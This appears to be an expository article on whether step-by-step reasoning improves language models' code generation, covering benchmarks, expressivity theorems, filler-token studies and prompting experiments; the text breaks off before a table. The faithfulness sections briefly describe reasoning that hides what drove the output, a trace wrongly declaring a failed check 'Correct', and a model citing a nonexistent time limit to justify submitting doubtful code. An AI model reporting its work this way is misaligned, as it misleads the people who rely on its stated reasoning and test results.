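# Step-by-step reasoning in code generation by language models: does it improve the code?

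## What does it mean for a model to reason before it writes code?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and continues it. Given a description of a programming task, it can continue with a program that does the task, which is called code generation. The model can also first write a few sentences on how the program will work, or pages of text that try out ideas and drop them. Many current models are trained to do the latter by default. It takes separate evidence to show that the text written before the code makes the code better, that the code follows from it, and that it explains where the code came from.

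### One token at a time

Language models write text one token at a time. A token is a small chunk of text, such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Software picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had left-to-right models write short Python functions, and noted that nobody needs to build in Python's grammar because the model learns it from data. The model may keep writing after it finishes the function. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the early code model Codex, and had to cut it off when it began a new function or class.

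Write x for the task and y1, y2, y3 and so on for the tokens of the program. The probability of the whole program is then a product:

p(y1 | x) × p(y2 | x, y1) × p(y3 | x, y1, y2) × …

If the model first writes a plan z, it then conditions each token of the code on z as well as on the prompt x and the earlier code tokens: p(y1 | x, z), p(y2 | x, z, y1), and so on. The plan can therefore affect every token, but it won't necessarily do so, because a token's probability can be almost the same with the plan as without it.

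### One problem, four ways

A small example task is to return the indices of two numbers in a list that add up to a given target. Python indices start at zero, so for the list [3, 2, 4] and the target 6, the answer is [1, 2]. The outputs below are invented but typical.

Direct generation means asking for the program without asking for a plan or reasoning first. The result might be:

```python
def two_sum(nums, target):
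    for i in range(len(nums)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(nums)):
            if nums[i] + nums[j] == target:
                return [i, j]
```

This tries every pair. It is correct, and slow on long lists.

A plan is a short statement of how the program will work, written before the code, without exploration or discarded ideas. For instance: "Go through the list once, keeping a dictionary from each number already passed to its index. For each new number, look up the target minus that number. If it is there, return both indices." The code after it might be:

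```python
def two_sum(nums, target):
    seen = {}
    for i, x in enumerate(nums):
        if target - x in seen:
            return [seen[target - x], i]
        seen[x] = i
```

With comments, the words sit inside the program:

```python
def two_sum(nums, target):
    # numbers already passed, with their indices
    seen = {}
    for i, x in enumerate(nums):
        # is the partner of x among them?
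        if target - x in seen:
            return [seen[target - x], i]
        # store x only after the lookup
        seen[x] = i
```

Each comment can affect only the lines below it. By the time the model writes the last comment, most of the program is already written.

A reasoning trace is the long exploratory text that some models write before they answer. A short one might run:

> The simplest way is to try every pair, but that is slow. I could sort the list and walk in from both ends, but sorting moves the numbers and I need their original positions. I'll use a dictionary instead, storing each number and then looking up its partner. I'll test this on [3, 2, 4] with a target of 6. I store 3, look up 6 − 3 = 3, find it, and return [0, 0]. That is wrong because it uses the same 3 twice, so I should look up first and store after. Now 3 needs another 3, which isn't stored. Next, 2 needs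 4, which isn't stored either. Then 4 needs 2, which is stored with index 1, so I return [1, 2], which is correct.

The model then writes the dictionary program. "Chain of thought" is the general term for the intermediate steps that a model writes in words before its answer.

### Scoring a program

All of these programs are right, and the usual way to find that out is to run them on test cases. The standard score is pass@1, the share of problems solved by a single generated program. Since generation involves chance, one program per problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c programs that passed every test, and estimated the chance that at least one of k programs passes as

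pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 1 this shrinks to c/n. The chance element can be large: on three example problems, Codex passed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Differences between two such percentages come in percentage points, or just "points".

Researchers often test models on three sets of problems. HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from Austin and colleagues, has 974 short Python tasks meant for entry-level programmers, with three tests each. LiveCodeBench, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), collects programming contest problems and their release dates, so that testers can leave out any problem old enough to be in a model's training data.

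Incorrect code can pass a benchmark if the tests are weak. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) expanded HumanEval's tests roughly eightyfold, nearly every model's score fell. A bigger problem now is that the benchmarks have become too easy. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) puts frontier models at or above 95% on both HumanEval and MBPP, and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the problem sets. *BenchEvolver* (2026) counted 57 of 80 hard problems in version 6 of LiveCodeBench as saturated for frontier models, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) treats that version as useful only for comparison with earlier work. A model that scores 95% without reasoning can gain at most 5 points from it, so a small gain on these benchmarks may reflect the limited room for improvement more than the effect of reasoning.

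### From scratchpads to trained reasoning

The idea started with predicting a program's output, rather than writing programs. Models did this badly when they had to answer at once, so in *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained a model to first write out the program's execution in a "scratchpad", line by line with the value of each variable. On small synthetic Python programs, the share of correct predictions rose from 20% to 41.5%. On human-written MBPP programs, the scratchpad at first did worse than answering directly (5.1% against 10.3%), and it reached 26.6% only after the researchers added far more training data. Learning to trace programs did not make the model better at writing them. Given 80 attempts per MBPP task, the trained model solved 54% of the tasks, against 62% for the original.

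Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect with no training. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its steps written out, and the model imitated the format. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM went from 17.9% to 56.9% and Codex from 19.7% to 63.1%. Small models gained nothing or got worse, producing fluent steps that made no sense. In two control experiments, the model either wrote a row of dots in place of the steps or gave its answer before the steps, and accuracy stayed near the baseline both times. So on these problems, the wording of the steps and their position before the answer both seemed to matter.

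Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then dropped the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* and just added "Let's think step by step". Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%, but accuracy on commonsense questions did not improve. Their procedure shows clearly how a model's output becomes part of its input. They pasted the text the model had produced after the question, added "Therefore, the answer is" and ran the model again.

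Researchers soon adapted such prompts to code. In *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, Pujar, Ceka and colleagues (2025) sort the adapted prompts into those that ask for a plan in ordinary language and those that ask for a skeleton of programming structures such as branches and loops.

The larger change was to train models to reason before they answer. Nye and colleagues had already suggested reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for correct answers and learns for itself how to use the scratchpad. Developers have since built models along these lines with a thinking mode, a trained setting in which the model writes a reasoning trace before it answers. Some models let the user switch the mode off or choose the level of effort. The traces can get very long. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole codebases, ran thirteen frontier models at the strongest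 effort setting that worked reliably, because at maximum effort some could exceed a limit of 128,000 output tokens in a single turn.

### What the traces contain

In *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 230 Python tasks from real code repositories to five open models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. Two annotators labelled the resulting 1,150 reasoning traces by hand, identifying 15 kinds of action in four phases.

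| Phase | Actions |
|---|---|
| Requirements gathering | identifying the task; understanding its context; identifying constraints |
| Solution planning | recalling knowledge; constructing control flow; comparing solutions; recognising ambiguity |
| Implementation generation | writing scaffold code; writing complete code |
| Reflection | creating unit tests; exploring alternatives afterwards; identifying edge cases; identifying flaws; checking style; asserting that the code is right |

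The invented trace above has several of these: the model compares solutions, tests its draft on an example, finds a flaw and ends with "Good". Of the five models studied, DeepSeek-R1-7B mostly went straight from requirements to answer, while the other four, all from Alibaba's Qwen team, went back to compare and revise. Halim and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the traces used in training.

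*Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a later study, suggests that the broad order is stable. It used a coarser scheme of eight actions to classify reasoning on 442 LiveCodeBench problems. In 91.4% of the traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528, understanding the problem, designing a solution, planning the implementation and verifying it came in that order, possibly with other steps in between. The same order appeared in only 17% of that model's traces on other coding tasks, such as debugging.

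Some of the traces give reason not to read them as a record of an engineer at work. In one, Qwen3-14B checked a function that converts file sizes to bytes. It calculated 1.5 × 1024³ as 1,990,659,072, when the true value is 1,610,612,736, and marked the test "Correct". In another, Qwen3-1.7B wrote that its code might misread a time string, called it "the best I can do under time constraints", and submitted it anyway, though the prompt had set no time limit. Halim and colleagues also found that complete code inside a trace does not always match the code in the final answer, partly because the final version omits explanatory text from the draft. Yin and colleagues judged whether a trace was coherent separately from whether the program was correct, and they decline to treat the patterns as direct evidence of what happens inside the model.

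### Improvement, causal influence, faithfulness

Reasoning improves the code if the model writes more correct programs with the steps than without them. Halim and colleagues could test this on the three Qwen3 models, whose thinking mode can be switched off. With it on, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 2 more of the 230 tasks, the 8-billion one solved 5 more, and the smallest solved 8 fewer. Differences that small could well be chance. Many of the tasks also depended on code that the prompt did not include, which reasoning cannot supply.

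The stated steps have a causal influence on the code if changing them changes the code. This can be tested by keeping the problem fixed, altering the steps and seeing what happens to the code. A correlation between the steps and correct code is not enough. Halim and colleagues found that traces in which the model wrote unit tests led to correct code somewhat more often. But the models wrote tests in 40% of traces for self-contained tasks and in under 11% for tasks with many dependencies, and the self-contained tasks were easier anyway. The tests may have helped, or they may just have been more common on easier problems.

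Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its output. Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought suggests how a model might have reached its answer, but that what the model actually computes remained an open question. A correct answer does not prove that the steps were sound. Of 50 correct answers to mathematics problems that they checked by hand, two followed from faulty reasoning and were right by coincidence.

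The two-number problem shows how these properties can occur separately. Suppose a model passes the tests in 150 of 200 attempts when it answers directly and in 180 when it writes a plan first. The plans all describe trying every pair, but the programs all use a dictionary. When someone replaces the plan with one about sorting, the model still writes the dictionary program and still passes 180 times. Asking for a plan improved the code, perhaps by steering the model towards a more careful style, but the plan's content neither influenced the program nor described it.

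Now suppose the task comes with a remark that the user's manager likes sorting. The model writes a plan to sort the list and walk in from both ends, "because this is fast", and the code follows the plan. For [3, 2, 4] and 6 it returns [0, 2], which are positions in the sorted list. In the original list those positions hold 3 and 4, which sum to 7, so the test fails. If we replace the plan with the dictionary plan, the code changes to match, so the plan has causal influence. But the plan made the result worse, since this model passes when it answers directly. The plan is also unfaithful, because it never mentions the manager's remark, even though the model no longer plans to sort when the remark is deleted.

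Finally, this exercise is very common, so a model may simply reproduce a solution it has memorised. It might first write, "This is a standard problem, so I'll give the usual dictionary solution." If the program does come from memory, that sentence is an accurate report, but deleting or replacing it would not change the program or how often it passes. The sentence is therefore faithful under the wider definition, but not under a stricter one that requires the answer to depend on the reasoning.

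## Why could intermediate text help a model write a correct program?

Writing a plan first may help a model because the extra tokens let it do more computation before it commits to code. The plan could also help by carrying information about the correct program. But when a model writes its own plan, it draws only on the prompt and its weights (the numbers set by training), and it has both of these when it writes the program directly. The information explanation therefore works for such plans only if it also takes into account the limits on the model's computation.

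### A limit on serial work

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. For each token, the network starts with a list of numbers that represents the token and its position. Each layer updates the list, partly through attention, which pulls in numbers from earlier positions. The top layer's output determines the probabilities for the next token. One layer can combine information from thousands of earlier tokens in parallel. But when each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous one, the number of layers limits how many steps fit into one pass.

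Suppose a model must work out which of five cups ends up first after a long series of shuffles. If it has to answer at once, it must follow all the shuffles in a single pass through its layers. If it can write down the order of the cups after each shuffle, each pass only has to apply one shuffle to an order already in the text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth to zero, because a result that took the whole stack of layers to compute becomes input to the first layer.

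Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this kind of shuffling. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. With steps, models with more than a small number of layers solved the task. The steps might have helped simply by giving the models more to learn from, so the researchers also trained models to predict the intermediate orders without letting them read those orders back. These models did not solve the shuffling task, but they did reasonably well at adding numbers modulo 7, which splits into parts a model can do in parallel.

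### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked which yes-or-no problems a transformer can solve for inputs of every length n if it may write t(n) tokens before it answers. The number of layers stays fixed while n grows. Calling this set of problems CoT(t(n)), they proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n),

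where ⊆ means "is contained in". TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer with a tape, solves in about t(n) steps. SPACE limits the cells of tape instead of the steps. They also proved that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in roughly t(n)² + n² steps. Together with their earlier result for immediate answers, this gives a scale:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
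|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | only problems that need about log n cells of memory |
| about n | everything a Turing machine solves in about n steps, but nothing that needs much more than n² |
| any polynomial in n | exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

TC⁰ is the set of problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates can solve when the circuit's depth stays fixed and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input.

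Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing intermediate tokens, one for each machine step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The tokens record changes to the tape, not its full contents, so the transformer has to work out the current symbol. It uses attention to add up the past moves to get the machine's position, find the last time the machine was there, and retrieve the symbol it wrote then.

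The construction assumes that the transformer calculates with about log n bits per number, that its attention averages evenly over the best-matching positions, that a position cannot attend to itself, and that the usual normalisation step is slightly more flexible than in standard models. The upper limits hold without the last three assumptions. The claim that n written tokens add power also depends on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a conjecture that theorists widely believe but have not proved. NC¹ is a class that includes the cup problem. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) listed even the question of whether TC⁰ equals P as open.

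Li and colleagues need no conjecture because their transformer uses less precise numbers, with a constant number of bits and rounding after every operation. Without written steps, such a transformer can compute only functions in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones. With T written steps, the transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates computes, by writing the value of one gate per token. However, their theorem allows a different transformer for each input length, with the circuit's wiring built into the position numbers.

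These theorems concern what a model could do with some choice of weights. The limits also apply to trained models, because training can't find weights that don't exist. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the positive results don't carry over in the same way, since training may never reach the weights that use the steps well. The theorems also describe inputs of unbounded length, so they give no figure for a particular model on a 300-word task. Kolaitis and Sengupta call connecting the theory to real trained models a central challenge for the field.

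The plans that people ask for in practice also differ from the text in these proofs. The tokens in the proofs are machine states and gate values, and their number grows with the input, while a three-sentence plan stays about the same length however hard the task is. In the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey, even log n written tokens leave a transformer inside TC⁰. The theorems therefore give little reason to expect a short plan to help much. They are more relevant to a long reasoning trace that works through an example value by value.

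### Code already contains intermediate steps

The theorems compare written steps with an immediate single-token answer, but a model that writes a program directly conditions each code token on all the code before it. A 300-token program therefore gives the model 300 passes in a row. The early tokens also store decisions. In the dictionary solution to the two-number problem, the line `seen = {}` sets the data structure, and the name `seen` indicates what it will hold. When the model reaches the `if` line, it doesn't have to choose an algorithm again. A helper function stores more of these decisions, since later lines can call it without working out its contents.

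Also, the computer that runs the program does much of the serial work. A model has to follow every shuffle to say which cup ends up first, but a program that answers the question needs only a short loop. That fits the scratchpad result of Nye and colleagues, in which learning to trace programs did not help a model write them.

Both points suggest that written steps can add less for code than for a mathematics problem with a one-number answer. Still, a model that starts directly with the program must choose a data structure before writing the loop that shows whether the choice was good, and it cannot take back a token. In the invented reasoning trace for the two-number problem, the model found its mistake by working through [3, 2, 4] step by step. Within a program, the natural place for such work is a comment. Text before the code should therefore help most when an early line depends on something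 that takes several steps to work out, such as which algorithm will be fast enough.

### Does a plan add information?

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, explain the benefit through information theory. With X for the task, C for the chain of thought and Y for the code, they write

P(Y | X) ≈ P(C | X) · P(Y | X, C).

The right-hand side is the probability that the model writes this particular chain and then this program. The exact formula adds that up over every chain the model might have written, so the approximation is good only when one chain accounts for nearly all the probability. Jin and colleagues then measure the value of the chain by

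I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C).

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(Y | X) is a reader's uncertainty about the correct code after reading the task, and H(Y | X, C) is the uncertainty that remains after also reading the chain.

Suppose a task asks for the most common word in a text but does not say how to break ties. The hidden tests are equally likely to require the tied word that comes first in the text or the one that comes first in the alphabet, and nothing else is uncertain, so H(Y | X) is 1 bit. If the user explains the rule, the uncertainty falls to zero, so the explanation provides 1 bit of information. If the model instead writes its own plan, such as "In a tie, return the word that comes first in the text," it has no basis for choosing that rule and is right half the time. The uncertainty is still 1 bit because the plan provides no information about which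 rule the tests use.

The same holds for any plan that a model writes from X and random sampling alone. Once X is fixed, such a plan is independent of the correct program, so P(C | X, Y) = P(C | X). It follows that H(Y | X, C) = H(Y | X) and I(Y; C | X) = 0, no matter how good the plan is. If the plan leads to more correct programs, it must do so by making the answer easier to compute. (If Y instead means whatever program the model goes on to write, the quantity can be large. But then it measures how much the code depends on the chain, whether or not the code is right.)

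A plan from a stronger model can give the coder new information, such as the correct order of arguments for an obscure library function. This is because the plan also depends on the stronger model's weights and on training data that the coder may not have learned from. It counts as information in the formula only if we treat the stronger model's weights as unknown, because for any fixed planner the plan again depends only on X and chance.

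In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, GPT-5-Mini wrote the short plans and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long reasoning. The coding model wrote its own steps only when the prompt said "Let's think step by step", and this was the only one of the four methods that lowered the average score on their Python benchmarks. The gains may therefore come from another model's help. Jin and colleagues use pass@1 as a stand-in for I(Y; C | X), which they never calculate.

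Jin and colleagues' account of bad plans also has a mathematical problem. They attribute the harm to reasoning that raises H(Y | X, C) above H(Y | X). A single misleading plan can increase uncertainty, but H(Y | X, C) is an average over all plans, and it cannot exceed H(Y | X) because an ideal reader would ignore plans that don't help. The paper assumes an "optimal decoder" when it connects information to better code, but a model that does worse after reading a bad plan is not an optimal decoder.

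### Information that a limited model can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a way to repair the argument. They define information relative to an observer with limited computing power. Let V be the set of prediction methods that the observer is able to use, and let H_V be the uncertainty that remains with the best method in V. The usable information that the chain adds is then

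I_V(C → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, C).

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of an observer limited to linear predictors, who may be unable to use information present in a nonlinear form. Suppose X is two random bits, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. X fully determines Y, yet a linear predictor given X can do no better than guess. Suppose the predictor is also given a third number, C, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. C follows from X, so I(Y; C | X) is zero. But the linear predictor can copy C and always be right, so C adds 1 bit of usable information.

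In ordinary information theory, processing data can never create information about something else, but Xu and colleagues emphasise that computation can increase usable information. For code, V would be whatever the model can work out in the passes it makes while writing the program directly. A reasoning trace that works out more than that adds usable information, even though the model wrote it alone. The theorems on depth indicate when this is possible.

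Usable information doesn't fall below zero, because the theory lets the observer ignore useless input. But a real model may follow a bad plan, and the measure can't show that harm. It can be negative if it uses the model's own probabilities instead of the best method in V. One could estimate this version by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to a correct program with and without the plan. But most tasks have many correct programs, so pass rates are usually more practical.

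### Could any extra text do the same?

In the arguments so far, written steps help because they store results. A competing explanation is that extra tokens help regardless of their content, because the model does some computation at every position. Researchers test this by putting filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small four-layer transformer to decide whether any three items in a list, each a short row of digits, sum to zero modulo 10. On lists of 12 items, the model scored 100% with dots before its answer and 66%, close to chance, when it answered immediately. On a related task about pairs, it scored 93.6% with dots, 78.7% without them and 95.1% with written steps. Dots suit these tasks because the model can check a different pair at each dot in parallel.

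It was hard to train the models to use dots. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71%, no better than without them. Dots helped only when the training data also included written steps that the model could carry out independently of one another. Steps that built on earlier results did not teach the model to use dots. Commercial models of the period, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on common question-answering and mathematics tests. Wei and colleagues had also found no benefit from dots in their control experiment.

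More recent models can benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on problems of the form "if x = 51 and y = 2x − 21, what is 3y − 79?" Filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. It also raised accuracy from 31% to 46% for Kimi K2.5, which had reasoning training but was tested with its reasoning trace blocked. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

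Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but on one task scrambled numbers or letters gave scores about 10 points lower. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet.

The model was storing results at the filler dots and using them, rather than just benefiting from the filler as it might from a reworded prompt. Brauer and colleagues tested this by copying the model's internal state at the dots from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different value of y. The answer changed in about 35% of cases, and in about 6% it became the answer to the first problem. But the model did not seem to be reasoning silently step by step. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as in an immediate answer, spread over more positions, whereas with written steps each value appeared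 just before the model wrote it.

Theory also sets a limit on filler. The dots are fixed in advance, so the model can process them all in parallel, and no result goes from the top layer back to the bottom. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with a polynomial number of blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. If the usual conjecture holds, no polynomial number of dots is enough to solve the cup problem at every length. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), more layers or more numerical precision does extend what a transformer with blank tokens can solve.

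All of these filler experiments used tasks with short answers rather than programs. Without filler, a model giving a short answer has very few token positions in which to compute. A program already provides hundreds, so putting dots before it should help less. The direct test for code is to put irrelevant text before the program and check whether pass@1 rises as much as it does with a plan.

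## Does asking for a plan first produce more correct code?

Asking for a plan first sometimes helps. With a 2022 version of Codex, a short plan raised pass@1 on HumanEval by 12 points over direct generation. Later models tend to gain less from writing their own steps, and several lose a few points. Most of the large gains in recent experiments come from plans that a different model wrote. The newest code-writing models in these experiments, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, date from 2025 and are well behind today's best models.

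### Three ways to ask

The simplest method is the prompt "Let's think step by step" from Kojima and colleagues, called zero-shot chain of thought because it includes no worked examples. For code, the model usually writes its steps and the program in one output, so the testing software has to extract the program from the text.

In *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023) split the work into two calls to the model. In the first, the prompt contains eight tasks with handwritten plans, then the new task, and the model writes a plan in the same style. In the second, the prompt contains the new task and that plan, and the model writes the code. Each example plan is a numbered list whose steps each start with a verb and name one small subtask, such as "Check if a number is prime", without explaining how to do it.

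One HumanEval task is to find the nth number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number. Codex wrote a four-step plan and then put the prime check in a separate function. Without a plan, it copied the sample answers from the prompt and then computed Fibonacci numbers without checking whether they were prime.

Structured chain of thought, from Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, also uses two calls, but the steps have the shape of a program. The outline first gives the inputs and outputs with their types. After that it may use three structures: a sequence of steps, a branch (if and else) and a loop. For the two-number problem it might look like this:

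```
Input: nums: list of int, target: int
Output: indices: list of int
1: set seen to an empty dictionary
2: for each index i and number x in nums do
3:     if target - x is in seen then
4:         return its stored index and i
5:     store x in seen with index i
```

The indentation shows which steps repeat, which an ordinary numbered list can leave unclear. The second prompt includes a warning that the outline may contain errors. In one of that prompt's worked examples, the code doesn't match the outline, perhaps by accident. The task is to find the first repeated character in a string. The outline returns the first character that occurs more than once, while the code returns the character whose second occurrence comes first. For "abba", the outline gives "a" and the code gives "b".

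### Gains on early models

The version of Codex that Jiang and colleagues tested solved 48.1% of HumanEval directly and 60.3% with self-planning, in which the model writes a plan before the code. But the self-planning prompt also contained eight worked examples, which can help by themselves. When the prompt showed eight tasks with their code and no plans, Codex scored 52.6%. So the plans added 7.7 points on HumanEval, and they added 2.2 on a checked subset of MBPP. On a stricter version of HumanEval, with over 100 extra tests per problem, the advantage over worked examples without plans fell to 2 points.

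The advantage over direct generation also nearly disappeared when the model had ten attempts at each problem, solving 76.3% of HumanEval at least once with a plan and 75.0% without. Planning may mostly have made the model more likely to write a correct program on the first try, without enabling it to solve many more problems. However, all ten attempts with a plan used the same one, so a bad plan would have hurt them all.

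Li and colleagues report that structured prompts gave a relative improvement of up to 13.79% over ordinary chain of thought. On HumanEval, ChatGPT scored 49.7% with direct generation, 53.3% with ordinary chain of thought and 60.6% with structured prompts. However, the comparison is flawed because the researchers used different temperatures, a setting that controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. They set it to 0.8 for the baselines but to 0 when the model turned a structured outline into code. A lower temperature often raises pass@1 without any change in the prompt. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) saw a Qwen model's score with direct generation rise from 21.0% to 26.2% when they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5.

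Li and colleagues got a better estimate by keeping the input and output lines but replacing the structured steps with ordinary ones. ChatGPT's score fell from 60.6% to 55.7%. If the temperatures were the same in both conditions, the structure added about 5 points.

### Plans from another model

Jin and colleagues compared five methods on six models: Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-Coder with 30 and 480 billion, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5. They used HumanEval, MBPP and four other sets of Python problems. MHPP has 210 mostly hard problems, BigCodeBench has practical tasks that call many libraries, OpenEval emphasizes multi-step planning, and CodeHarmony has tasks that language models made from open-source code.

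The paper reports a mean pass@1 of 54.10% for direct generation, 52.03% for zero-shot chain of thought, 57.60% for self-planning, 56.65% for structured chain of thought and 58.86% with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Averaging the individual scores gives slightly different means of 53.8%, 52.0%, 57.7%, 56.6% and 58.5%, in the same order, partly because the paper's row of averages swaps direct generation and zero-shot chain of thought for two of the models. The gains below are percentage-point differences from direct generation, calculated by averaging the individual scores over the six coders.

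| Benchmark | Direct pass@1 | Zero-shot chain of thought | Self-planning | Structured | DeepSeek-R1 trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 26.1% | −5.3 | +0.8 | −3.6 | +4.7 |
| CodeHarmony | 67.3% | −1.6 | −1.8 | −2.1 | −3.2 |
| HumanEval | 86.3% | −2.3 | +5.7 | +6.0 | +7.3 |
| MBPP | 56.6% | −1.4 | −1.2 | −0.8 | +3.4 |
| MHPP | 39.0% | +1.1 | +17.9 | +16.2 | +14.7 |
| OpenEval | 47.6% | −1.4 | +2.0 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
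| Mean | 53.8% | −1.8 | +3.9 | +2.8 | +4.7 |

The paper reports that self-planning, structured steps and the DeepSeek-R1 traces have an average benefit of 5–12%, which is 2.8 to 4.7 points. Most of that comes from MHPP, one of the six benchmarks. On the other five, self-planning adds 1.1 points on average, structured steps 0.1 and the DeepSeek-R1 traces 2.7.

The bigger problem is that these plans, outlines and traces all came from GPT-5-Mini or DeepSeek-R1, not from the models writing the code. GPT-3.5 solved 68.3% of HumanEval directly, 89.0% with GPT-5-Mini's plans and 95.7% with DeepSeek-R1's traces, which matches GPT-5's direct score. Reasoning traces often contain a complete draft of the program, so GPT-3.5 may have mostly copied it. These gains therefore don't show that a model's own plan helps. Testing that would require each model to write its own plans in the same format.

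The results also depend on which model writes the plan. Jin and colleagues also had a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model fill in the structured template. On five languages, including Python and JavaScript, all six coders did worse with its outlines than with none, by 1.5 to 5.5 points. With GPT-5-Mini's outlines, five of the six did better than with none, and GPT-5 did worse. GPT-5-Mini's outlines were also more than twice as long, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of quality from that of length. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) gives the same plans to different coders.

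With zero-shot chain of thought, where the coders did write their own steps, scores fell by an average of 1.8 points. This is weak evidence that the method hurts, because four of the 36 scores account for three quarters of the loss. Both Qwen3 models fell to exactly 14.19% on BigCodeBench and exactly 85.98% on HumanEval, although one has sixteen times as many parameters as the other. The identical scores could be due to chance or to a mistake in extracting the code or copying the results. Without those four scores, the average loss is about half a point.

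### Models that write their own steps

Liu and colleagues had each coding model write its own steps. One prompt asked for a "Pseudocode" section (an outline between words and code) followed by the program, and the other asked only for the program. The tasks were every task in MHPP and 298 tasks from BigCodeBench. The scores for the first three models come from runs at temperature 0.5.

| Model | Benchmark | Direct pass@1 | Pseudocode first |
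|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | MHPP | 17.1% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | MHPP | 25.2% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | BigCodeBench | 7.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | MHPP | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | MHPP | 21.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | BigCodeBench | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | MHPP | 55.2% | 49.0% |

The paper applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether differences lean in one direction, to all its paired results. This gave p = 0.705, so there is no evidence of an overall gain or loss. The paper nevertheless rejects the hypothesis of no difference, because the effects vary between models. They may well vary, but this test doesn't measure variation between models.

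GPT-5-mini lost 6 points on MHPP when it had to write pseudocode first. Yet in Jin and colleagues' experiments, plans from GPT-5-mini raised other models' scores on the same benchmark by 16 to 18 points. A model that can write a useful plan for a weaker model may not need to write one for itself. GPT-5 models can also reason in a hidden trace before they answer, so they may do some reasoning first even when asked for code directly.

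Another result from Liu and colleagues suggests that pseudocode can make up for a vague prompt. They told the model that the task description might contain typos or odd wording and that it should infer the intended behaviour, though they had not altered the descriptions. For Qwen2.5-Coder on MHPP at the lower temperature, this note raised the direct-generation score from 26.2% to 32.4%, a larger gain than pseudocode had produced. With the note in place, asking for pseudocode lowered the score slightly, to 31.0%.

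Results for six older models are similar. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, gave each model 195 tasks from real Python projects, three times per prompt. Five of the models, including GPT-4o, scored between 0.5 and 1.5 points lower when told to think carefully and explain the answer step by step. The sixth, Mistral-7B, scored 3.4 points higher.

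### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on requests and suitable responses. Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, tested both versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with and without the comment "# Think step by step before implementing" at the start of the prompt. These are their pass@1 scores on HumanEval:

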